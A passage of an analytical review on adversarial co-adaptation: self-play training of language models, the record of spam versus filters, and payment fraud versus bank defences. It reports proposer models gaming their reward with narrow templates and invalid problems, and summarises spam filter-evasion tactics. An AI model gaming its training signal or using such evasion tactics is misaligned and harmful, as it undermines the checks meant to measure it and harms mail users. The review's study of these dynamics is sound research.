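The 5% figure is the share of invalid problems that enter the training data, not the share of the training data that is invalid. If nine in ten proposed problems were invalid, admitting 5% of those would make about 31% of the admitted problems invalid. Invalid problems can also lead to more invalid problems, because they change what the proposer learns to write. Pu and colleagues contrast this with work on fixed sets of problems, where training tolerated errors in up to 15% of the checks.

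Another run suggests that even a 5% leak isn't safe. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced the leak. Validation accuracy stayed close to that of the strict-gate run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, against 0.674 with the strict gate. It isn't clear why a late leak did so much more damage than one present from the start. The difference could be chance, since there appears to have been only one run per setting.

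A strict gate didn't produce open-ended growth either. In the run with truth rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly by reusing old ones, and stopped improving after about step 440. In the strict-gate run of the leakage test, fewer than 1% of late proposals were eligible for training. Loosening the gate didn't help, because few proposals were at the right difficulty for the solver.

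### Narrow problems, old problems and predictable answers

Several groups have studied why proposers stop producing useful problems. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds and found that most of the deterioration happened between the first and second. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the solver's average success on new problems rose from 0.71 to 0.92, above the 0.7 cutoff at which training discards a problem as too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of proposals fell in the useful range, which is the kind of disengagement the reward was supposed to prevent.

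Two common measures of variety stayed flat despite the stagnation. One measures how much wording the questions share, and the other how many are unlike any question from earlier rounds. The stagnation did show up in measures of how many distinct types of question there were and how much a model could learn from them.

Dineen and colleagues think the problem comes from a difference between language and games. In Go, the rules make it hard to construct a difficult position that doesn't demand good play. A proposer that writes in ordinary language can settle on a few templates that reliably confuse the solver, without learning what makes a question hard.

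One way to stop the proposer from relying on fixed phrases is to ban a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, with a new selection for every batch. Banning 25% raised the solver's average score on mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8 in the larger model, but lowered it from 38.3 to 36.5 in the smaller one, which has 4 billion parameters. The restriction also didn't stop the proposer's own answers from becoming less accurate. In every version, the share that were correct fell from between 56% and 81% in the first round to between 32% and 39% in the last.

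Old types of problem can also come back. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, point out that R-Zero penalises repetition only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse last round's questions without penalty. Changing a problem's setting can also hide repetition, since a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues translated each question into a short program and compared the programs. By this measure, repetition rose both within and between rounds, while R-Zero's repetition penalty fell.

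The return of old questions has been called "mode cycling", and it resembles the cycling that comes from forgetting. But rising similarity to earlier rounds doesn't prove that old questions returned, because a proposer that never moved on would produce the same result. Telling the two apart would require a record of which question types appeared in each round.

The remedy in *R-Diverse* is close to an opponent archive. It stores past questions, penalises new ones that resemble them, and mixes some old ones into the solver's training. With this and the program comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6, compared with R-Zero's best of 49.1.

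The solver can also cause disengagement by becoming too predictable. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Under one popular training method, the solver's entropy, a measure of how random its output is, fell rapidly. A solver that makes nearly the same attempt eight times will succeed eight times or not at all. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had no signal to learn from, and the solver did no better than it would have without a proposer. This can happen without either side being much stronger than the other. Chae and colleagues also saw entropy fall in Absolute Zero, though more slowly when they stopped training the proposer.

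### How far better designs have got

Almost every failure above came with a remedy that helped, which is a good reason to see them all as engineering faults. Newer systems also commonly screen problems for validity. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards invalid tasks and gives the proposer no reward for them, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses an optimisation program to verify each problem first. *CompassPlay* (2026) goes beyond validity and rewards problems that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference tasks. In theorem proving, it matched a 150-round run that rewarded only difficulty, while using 40% less computing.

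Early gains may not continue in long runs. Bailey and colleagues ran 200 rounds, in which their models produced more than 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each theorem the solver couldn't yet prove, the proposer wrote an easier, related one, and a third copy of the model, the Guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the human-derived targets.

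By the end, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the 3,323 targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had eight in every round, or about 1,600 in all. In a fairer comparison, the smaller model's estimated long-run success rate was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the Guide lowered this rate only slightly, from 67.1% to 65.5%. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the unproved targets, the entire advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

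These limits come from fitting the share of theorems proved, R, to the number of attempts generated, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, A is the eventual limit, C₀ is the number of attempts at the halfway point, and B sets how quickly the curve approaches the limit. Any curve of this form levels off, and no success rate can pass 100%, so the fit can't show whether growth would otherwise have continued. R also can't fall, because it counts every theorem proved at any point in the run. The share of targets the solver could prove within eight attempts rose steadily, which is better evidence that it didn't get worse, as R-Zero's solver did.

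*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports an even longer run, of 34 billion tokens. The model trained on no natural data, yet its predictions of real text, images and music improved steadily as computing increased. They also improved faster than the predictions of a model trained on non-adapting programs from the same space. This is the best evidence here against an early plateau. But the improvement follows a power law, in which each doubling of computing removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so the gains keep shrinking and there is no runaway growth.

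Other designs let the judge improve too. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains it on pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solved sub-problems should usually be better than one written in a single attempt. The J-Zero system improved through at least ten rounds, while the comparison systems got worse after two.

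In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and evolved the software around it rather than the model itself. A new code reviewer replaced the old one only if it scored higher on a fixed set of patches with known verdicts. After the first replacement, reviewers also earned credit for rejecting patches that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting coding agent passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% with a fixed evaluator, and the search kept finding improvements after the search with a fixed evaluator had stalled.

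Most of these longer runs depend on something neither model can change, such as a proof checker, a list of target theorems or a set of past decisions. *SPADE* (2026) makes the same point about PasoDoble, which based its problems on an existing body of knowledge and got past R-Zero's plateau. A mail provider could use a gate without the spammer's cooperation, because it chooses which messages its filter trains on. But the provider can't rerun a user's spam report to check whether it gives the same result.

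## The record of email spam and spam filters

Email spam provides the longest measured record of a contest between adaptive filters and adaptive senders. Researchers can come close to testing filters from one period against spam from another, because Bruce Guenter's public spam archive goes back to 1998 and old releases of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, are still available.

### How filters learn and spammers get feedback

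SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, one of which looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each rule has a score, and the filter classes a message as spam if the scores of all the rules it matches add up to more than a threshold, usually 5. It also uses statistical methods that learn from examples of spam and legitimate mail. The simplest of these, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in the two kinds of mail and calculates

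odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

where each r is a word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose the prior odds are even and "prize" is 20 times as common in spam. A message containing "prize" then has odds of 20 to 1. If the spammer adds "meeting", which is five times as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall to 4 to 1.

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how early filters blocked predictable subject lines and then suspicious phrases in the body. Spammers found ways around both methods. They broke up suspicious words with punctuation or invisible web code, and added ordinary English words to confuse filters that counted words. Some filters then removed this clutter before checking the message, and also treated it as evidence of spam.

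To adapt like this, spammers need to know what gets through. In *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues studied the feedback spammers receive by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm gave each computer a message template, lists of interchangeable words and about 1,000 addresses. The computer reported which deliveries had succeeded, with error codes for the rest. These reports didn't show whether a message landed in the inbox or the spam folder. But nine of the 188 campaign runs went to at most a tenth as many addresses as the others, and Kreibich and colleagues believe these were tests of what filters would let through.

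### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the contest as a game with explicit payoffs. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one for each added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The filter gains one point for each correct decision, loses one for each spam message it lets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. With these payoffs, it should block a message only if the odds of spam are above (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. In the example above, adding "meeting" would therefore get the message through.

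Dalvi and colleagues tested how well spam filters work when spammers disguise their messages, using mail from a linguistics mailing list that included 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them when they were not disguised, and all 481 when the spammer added the most innocent-looking words. The researchers then built a filter that takes into account which original messages a spammer might have disguised as the one it receives. Against the same attack, it missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

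When the game continued for many rounds, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer adds innocent-looking words, and they stop looking innocent once the filter retrains on that spam. The spammer then switches to other words, and after the next retraining the first set looks innocent again because it has disappeared from recent spam. Forgetting causes this cycling, and Dalvi and colleagues didn't test whether keeping spam from earlier rounds would have stopped it.

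The game assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the spammer knows exactly how the first filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the second assumption unrealistic. They developed efficient methods for learning enough about a simple filter to get past it, and the methods worked on real spam data. A spammer without inside knowledge can therefore still adapt, but has to put some effort into learning what the filter does.

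### Old filters on new spam

*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness barely changed over two years, even though both the filter and the spam changed. This real result is as ambiguous as the constant 50% in the invented example.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, came closest to resolving the ambiguity. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009, on the same 2.2 million messages, which Guenter's archive had collected between 1998 and 2010. They used only rules about the messages themselves, because old versions of the outside blacklists that other rules consult weren't always available. The rules changed a lot between releases. The 2003 release, for example, kept 308 of the previous 655 rules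 and added 283.

Guerra and colleagues first looked at the rules that were new in each release. These matched the most spam around the time the release came out and less in later years, except in the 2009 release, probably because it was too recent. They then checked which release matched the most rules in each message. Every release except the first, which had no predecessor in the test, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

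Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers drop their tactics once a new release of SpamAssassin detects them. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if spammers ignored the filter. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so if spam changes for any reason, a new release should fit the previous year's spam best.

The sharp drop after 2006 may also be due to how the archive collected spam. Wang, Irani and Pu studied the same archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*. They report that one of its spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam) received a flood of mail in 2006. Most of it duplicated other spam in the archive, and Guenter later disabled the trap. The 2006 sample may therefore contain a lot of one kind of spam that disappeared from the archive once the trap was disabled.

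Another part of the study by Guerra and colleagues provides stronger evidence of progress. It sorted the messages into four groups according to which releases detected them. The table shows the percentage of each group that each release detected, and the last row shows the average weighted by group size.

| Group | Share of messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
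| Most common before 2002 | 11 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| Most common 2002–2004 | 41 | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Most common from about 2004 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Growing from 2007 | 12 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| All messages | 100 | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

Across the collection, the detection rate rose from 30% to 87%, with one small drop along the way. Later releases mostly still detected spam from 2002 to 2004 and also detected newer kinds, as one would expect from escalation on the filter's side. However, the first row shows forgetting, since the 2009 release detected none of the oldest group. That kind of spam had become rare, but Guerra and colleagues noticed a slight increase in recent years. They suggest combining old and new filters, which resembles an opponent archive.

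There are two reasons to be cautious about the 87%. The test contained no legitimate mail, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. And all the spam dates from before or shortly after the 2009 release, which gives that release an advantage over the older ones.

The table is weaker evidence on whether spammers became more capable. New kinds of spam did get past old filters, but they may only have been different from earlier spam. Evidence of escalation would require later spam to do better against future filters too, but the 2009 release detected nearly all of the two newest groups.

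Spam from any one year also mixed old and new techniques. In 2010 the newest release best matched about 60% of messages, and older releases best matched the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers used outdated software or still believed in old techniques. A filter therefore faces many opponents at different stages, whereas most mathematical models have only one. Spam traps may exaggerate this variety, because they also collect crude messages that no real filter would let through.

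### Tactics that disappeared, stayed or returned

In 2006, Pu and Webb used one SpamAssassin release to track individual spam tactics over time. According to Guerra and colleagues, Pu and Webb found that some tactics disappeared while others coexisted with the filters that detected them. Guerra and colleagues added the date SpamAssassin first had a rule against each tactic. Subject lines all in capitals fell from 13% of spam before the rule to 1% afterwards. Subject lines with illegal characters rose from 1% to 5%, and declined only after 2008.

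Most tactics became less common after a filter release that detected them, but many might have declined anyway. Pu and Webb, for instance, thought that filters had made spammers stop hiding words with web code, but the tactic began to decline at the end of 2003, before the SpamAssassin rules against it came out in 2004. Other filters may have detected it sooner, or spammers may have had another reason to give it up.

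Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They added a third category from the original study, "complex", for tactics that fluctuated a lot or combined several trends:

| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Coexisting | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

The two studies found similar shares of extinct tactics, partly because of how Irwin and Friedman defined extinction. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also count a tactic as extinct if it was consistently absent. Their SpamAssassin release was newer and kept only 383 of the previous version's 795 tests.

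Using a filter's rules to track tactics has a more basic problem. If a spammer changes a small detail so that the rule for a tactic no longer matches, the tactic appears to die out even though it is working better than before. Irwin and Friedman suggest that this may explain many of the extinctions.

Apparent returns to old spam tactics are just as hard to interpret. Guerra and colleagues found that the 2007 filter release became the best match for a growing share of spam in 2010. They suggest that spammers returned to an old tactic because the 2009 release detected it poorly. That would be cycling, but some spam comes back for reasons unrelated to filters. When Fawcett tracked words in one person's spam during 2002, some appeared constantly, while others came in short bursts. "Christmas" surged late in the year, and presumably does so every year.

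### How quickly spam changes

According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan concluded in a 2004 study that the volatility of spam is a myth. Sullivan ran SpamAssassin's rules on 2,500 spam messages and reduced the results to two dimensions. One was stable over time and accounted for 70% of the information, while the other changed and accounted for 16%.

The sample was small, and a fixed set of rules can't detect a tactic that no rule covers. The percentages also don't show whether a change gets spam past a filter. In Dalvi's game, adding 20 words was enough to get every spam message through without changing the rest of the message.

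However, there is other evidence of slow change. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows one rule, which matched a formatting quirk in about 17% of a large spam collection. The rule became public in May 2004 and was included in a full release that September. It worked about as well as before for the first four months, then declined very slowly, and still caught a good portion of spam a year after publication. The rule was chosen to show that a successful rule can last, so it isn't typical. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated software that they couldn't update, or cared more about AOL's filters than SpamAssassin's.

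Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how quickly a learning filter goes out of date. They defined error as the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message. For one person's mail, the error was 0.02% when the training mail was from the previous month, and 0.1% to 0.2% when it was six or seven months old. For another person's mail, the error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over a similar period, which is within the margin of error.

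In one study, a filter trained on old legitimate mail and new spam began to block recent legitimate messages, because it had learned to recognise recent dates and server names instead of spam. Removing these clues fixed most of the problem.

The text of spam seems to change faster than the way spammers send it. Martins da Cruz and Cormack got nearly perfect accuracy from the technical headers alone, but did much worse with the text alone. In the fifteen-year archive, Wang and colleagues found that "business news" was the most common topic until 2004, and that the leading topic changed often after that. So Sullivan and those who call spam volatile may both be right, because they measured different parts of it.

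Comparisons over longer periods are less clear. In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) trained filters on five public collections from 2000 to 2010. The filters were more than 95% accurate on mail from their own collection, but some did far worse on mail from the others. The largest error in the main comparison, 48.81%, came from pairing a collection from 2000 with one from 2010. But the 2000 collection comes from a mailing list for linguists, so the error partly reflects whose mail it was.

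One filter trained on mail from 2007 caught 97% of the spam from 2018, but it also wrongly blocked between 27% and 74% of the legitimate mail in the other four collections. It may have caught the new spam because it tended to block any unfamiliar mail, so the result is not strong evidence that spam had hardly changed. The test also included only English messages, which made up 76% of Guenter's archive in 2010 but 18% in 2018.

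### Why better filters did not lead to runaway growth

None of these studies shows runaway growth in the sophistication of spam, and the economics of spam may explain why. *Tightening the net*, a 2006 review by Carpinter and Hunt, gives a hypothetical example in which a spammer emails 200 million addresses about a $50 product and 0.001% of the recipients buy it. The 2,000 sales total $100,000, and the spammer earns a 25% commission of $25,000.

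If a better filter lets through only a tenth as many messages, the commission falls to $2,500. The spammer could try to outwit the filter or, if sending is cheap, send ten times as much mail. Kreibich and colleagues describe how better filters led spammers to recruit more hijacked computers and send ever more mail. According to Wang and colleagues, spam rose from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 90%. The number of spam messages per legitimate message therefore grew about 81-fold, from one-ninth to nine.

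Spam volume didn't grow indefinitely, and its growth doesn't show that spam became more capable. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the security company Kaspersky that spam's share of email fell throughout 2012, to its lowest level in five years. They don't think the business was dying, because spam was taking more complicated routes and changing its topics more often. But those changes don't show that spam got past filters more easily.

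Even inside Storm, many campaigns made little effort to vary their messages. Nearly half used a single template. The long-running campaign for pharmaceuticals used almost 70,000 templates in 241 days, but nearly all the differences were in a serial number in the header, and the message itself had only ten versions. In Richardson's terms, the spammers reacted weakly to better filters, because they had a cheaper way to make money.

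Filters are also constrained, because blocking more spam risks blocking legitimate mail. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking legitimate mail from 10 points to 1,000, the ordinary filter blocked a message only if the odds that it was spam were at least about 500 to 1. The number of unaltered spam messages it missed rose from 94 to 165. Fawcett cites the argument that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search their spam folders for it.

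The newest spam in these studies is from 2018, so they don't show what happened once language models could write the messages. Storm's operators could already vary a message's wording easily by swapping words in a template, but they seldom changed its content. A language model can rewrite the whole message for each recipient. This would weaken filters that rely on text, but might have much less effect on those that rely on how the mail was sent.

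### Cutting off hosting and payment

Spammers also depend on services that they can't easily replace. The Storm botnet had already shrunk by mid-2008, and its activity stopped on 21 September that year when its hosted servers went offline. Two months later the hosting company McColo shut down, and one person's daily spam dropped abruptly in the mail that Martins da Cruz and Cormack studied. One mailbox isn't enough to tell how much spam fell worldwide, and the study, which was about training filters, didn't examine how long the effect lasted.

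The spam business as a whole survived. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam in three months of 2010. They explain that spammers had responded to earlier shutdowns by renting "bulletproof" hosting, which ignores complaints, and by spreading their sites over thousands of hijacked computers.

Levchenko and colleagues then looked for a choke point, a scarce resource that many spammers share. They followed links in spam to shops selling pharmaceuticals, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases. In one case, Grum, a network of hijacked computers, sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a shop with a Russian domain name, registered nine days earlier, and a web server in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

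Banks were harder to replace than domain names and servers. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the advertised goods in the three categories. If these banks refused the business, the shops would have to find others, even if their messages got past filters. The study didn't test the effect of cutting off payments, so it doesn't show how quickly the shops could have found new banks.

This choke point exists only where the spammer needs to sell something. Wang and colleagues found that by 2013 the most common topic in the archive was "account information", which included fake notices from social media sites that tried to steal passwords or card details. They don't connect this change to pressure on payments. But someone who steals a card number doesn't need a bank that will accept payments for counterfeit watches. A bank then has to detect the fraud when the thief uses the card.

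## The record of payment fraud and fraud detection

The record of payment fraud is more useful than that of spam in one respect, because banks count the money stolen, and dividing it by the money people spent gives a loss rate as well as a total. The record also covers two large changes in defence. Fraud moved from shops to online payments after banks introduced chip cards. Scams in which victims send the money themselves grew as online card payments became safer.

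### How a bank detects fraud

A fraud model gives each payment a risk score based on details such as the amount and the shop's terminal. The payments with the highest scores become alerts, and a small team of investigators checks as many of them as it can. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two models. One trains on the investigators' verdicts, which arrive quickly, and the other on labels ("fraud" or "genuine") that arrive later, often after a customer has noticed a strange payment.

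*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block defrauded cards in a real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. For most, blocking took up to a week or ten days.

An invented example shows how much this delay is worth to a thief. Suppose a new tactic earns £10,000 a day until the model has seen labelled examples of it, and £1,000 a day afterwards. The bank retrains the model as soon as labels arrive. Over 30 days, the thieves earn:

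| | Labels after 1 day | Labels after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same tactic throughout | £39,000 | £120,000 |
| New tactic every 10 days | £57,000 | £300,000 |

In the bottom right cell, the thieves earn the full £10,000 every day, even though the model learns every tactic they use. This model would look excellent in a test on last month's fraud. If the bank trains only on recent fraud, the thieves may be able to rotate a few old tactics instead of inventing new ones, as the spammer did in Dalvi's game.

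Investigators shorten the delay in labelling payments, but only for those the model already flags. A new tactic that gets low scores triggers no alerts, so its labels have to come from victims' reports. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that performance estimates become biased when a model's own decisions determine which labels it gets. Checking some payments at random would help, but fraud is rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, counts about 17 million fraudulent card payments among 111 billion in 2024. At that rate, investigators would have to check about 6,500 random payments, on average, to find one fraud.

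Late labels also make it harder to notice that a model has gone out of date. Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when the model's error rate changes, but they need labels to calculate that rate. Tools that work without labels detect only changes in the payments themselves, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains. If a scammer persuades customers to make payments that look like their usual ones, these tools detect no change. But a bank can sometimes learn from a defrauded account's next transaction. In the system with the measured delays, more than 90% of defrauded accounts had one within a day of the first fraud, long before most labels arrived.

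### From shops to online payments

Thieves can copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit card, but a chip is much harder to copy. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that card fraud on remote payments, which include online, phone and postal orders, rose significantly in many countries in the 2000s, immediately after those countries introduced chips.

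In the United Kingdom, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association. Fraud in remote purchases accounted for £423.5 million, or 71%, of card fraud losses in 2025. In the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), remote payments made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud.

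The United States began to introduce chips only in 2015 and had no such surge. On the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, remote fraud rose from $143 per $100,000 spent in 2013 to $169 in 2015, and by less than $20 over the next two years. Hayashi suggests this was because fraud in shops was still easy, as thieves could use the magnetic stripe and often didn't need a PIN, and because American companies already had fairly good tools against remote fraud. The first reason fits the idea that thieves move when their old target becomes harder, but the data can't show how much each reason contributed.

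*In the Post-EMV World, Online Fraud May Decline*, a trade magazine article in Digital Transactions, says that American online fraud did boom. That may describe total losses rather than the fraud rate. Remote spending on those debit networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so losses would have grown as much even at a constant rate.

The table shows losses per 100,000 spent, in local currency. The American and Australian figures come from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026). The French figures come from *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (Beau and Lasalle, 2026), a summary by France's payment security observatory, the OSMP.

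| | Year | In person | Remote | All cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEA | 2024 | 7 | 91 | 33 |
| France | 2025 | – | 124 (online only) | 47 |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | – | – | 57 |
| Australia | 2023 | 10 | 192 | – |
| United States (debit only) | 2023 | 51 or 142, depending on the network | over 192 | – |

Countries define fraud differently, so small gaps between their fraud rates mean little. But the rate of in-person fraud on American debit cards is at least seven times the EEA rate, which is hard to explain by differences in definition.

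### Strong authentication in Europe

European rules require "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments, meaning that the payer must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. In France, remote card fraud was above €200 per €100,000 until 2020. Fraud on online card payments, which exclude phone and post orders, was €155 per €100,000 in 2024 and €124 in 2025. Authentication probably explains part of the decline, but Hayashi notes that France also adopted other measures, including machine-learning models and real-time monitoring.

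Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. This comparison isn't an experiment, because banks and merchants choose many of the payments that skip authentication. Among bank transfers, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks applying authentication mostly to riskier transfers.

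Exceptions to the strong authentication rules became easier targets for fraud. In 2024, French online card payments with strong authentication lost €91 to fraud per €100,000 spent, while exempted payments made outside 3-D Secure, the standard authentication system, lost €386. In June 2024, France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means (OSMP) began a plan to secure remote card payments that don't use 3-D Secure. By 2025, the rate for these exempted payments had fallen from €386 to €305, and the rate for payments that merchants initiate under a standing agreement had fallen from €314 to €222.

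Over the same period, fraud on card orders by phone and post rose from €271 to €322. The rise came in the second half of 2025. OSMP (2026) had reported a fall to €246 in the first half and called the early results very positive. If spending was the same in both halves and the OSMP didn't revise its figures, the second-half rate must have been about €400. The rise could be displacement, but one half-year is weak evidence of that.

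The larger shift was towards deceiving the payer. French losses from fraud by manipulation rose from €269 million in 2021 to €384 million in 2024 and €516 million in 2025. All of the €132 million increase in 2025 came from bank transfers. Losses from payment fraud that didn't involve manipulation fell by about €87 million that year. In the EEA, manipulation rose from 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 to 74% in 2024. EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, and that manipulation will require new measures.

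### Mandatory reimbursement in the United Kingdom

Authentication does little to stop fraud in which the victim willingly makes the payment, so the UK's Payment Systems Regulator changed who bears the loss. Since October 2024, payment companies have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's companies each pay half. Across the EEA, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. In Richardson's terms, the British rule should make the companies react more strongly to fraud. The change was largest for the recipients' companies, which previously had little financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

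Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compares 2023 with the first year of the rule. The monthly value of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which victims make the payments themselves, fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent through the main domestic system.

The pattern across companies suggests that the rule was partly responsible. Among the companies that Frontier Economics studied, the five that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that ratio by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest ratios reduced theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't reduce it at all. But the companies with the worst records also had the most room to improve, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one. The rule applied to every company at once,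 so researchers can't compare these companies with any that were unaffected.

Some of the fraud may have moved to other kinds of payment. Losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase more than half the size of the domestic fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, well before the rule began.

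### When the statistics disagree

UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, which seems to contradict Frontier Economics. The main reason for the difference is that Frontier Economics counts a scam on the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts it on the date the company closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 losses probably began before the rule. When Frontier Economics counted scams in a similar way to UK Finance and left out investment scams, the trends roughly agreed.

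This doesn't settle whether the rule worked. Frontier Economics' main estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams made up 38% of the losses in UK Finance's figures, and the rule's effect on them is unknown. More recent claims figures don't help much either, partly because they reflect when companies closed claims rather than when the scams took place. PSR (2026) reports that companies closed about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), the amount reimbursed that quarter was the highest yet, at £72.6 million.

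A more general objection is that fraud statistics depend on reporting and definitions as much as on crime. UK Finance counts cards and accounts rather than people, and leaves failed attempts out of its case totals. In one survey, only half of authorised push payment fraud victims had asked for their money back. Refunds could encourage more victims to report fraud, making it appear to grow, though Frontier Economics found no evidence of this. Companies could also save money by classifying a claim as a dispute over poor goods or services, which the refund rule excludes.

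The objection undermines a claim based on one year's change in British scam losses. It is much less convincing against the 87% fall in counterfeit card losses or the large gap between countries for in-person fraud.

### Skill, weaker targets or a constant loss rate

Fraud across all payment methods in France rose by 3.8% in 2025, to €1.24 billion, while the value of payments rose by 4.2%, so the overall loss rate barely changed, at about €3.4 per €100,000. In the EEA, the rate stayed near €2 per €100,000 from 2022 to 2024. Large transfers, which have very low fraud rates, account for most of the money in these totals, so the stable rates do not show that fraud takes a fixed share of spending. The British card fraud rate, which excludes such transfers, fell from £84 per £100,000 in 2016 to £57 in 2025.

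Movement to weaker targets has the best support, because it appears in several countries and often follows a change in defences. British scams are a particularly clear case. In some, the victim means to pay a real company or person, but a criminal substitutes different account details. Banks can often catch this by checking whether the name matches the account. These scams fell from over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams involving advance fees or fake sellers, investments and romances rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. In these scams, the name matches because the victim intends to pay the criminal's account. Slow reporting of investment scams exaggerates the recent rise, but it can't explain why the first kind declined.

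The evidence that skill has escalated is weaker. UK Finance says criminals now talk victims into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect online payments. This gets around a defence that earlier thieves didn't face, but it may not take more skill than copying a card. The number of card fraud cases doubled between 2016 and 2025, but the average loss per case fell from about £340 to £158. UK Finance credits authentication for the smaller losses.

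UK Finance's figures imply that banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. Like the 50% in the spam example, these rates compare defences with attacks from the same period, so they show only that the gap has shifted in the banks' favour. Both sides might have become more skilled, or thieves might be making more attempts with little chance of success.

Better data could separate the three explanations:

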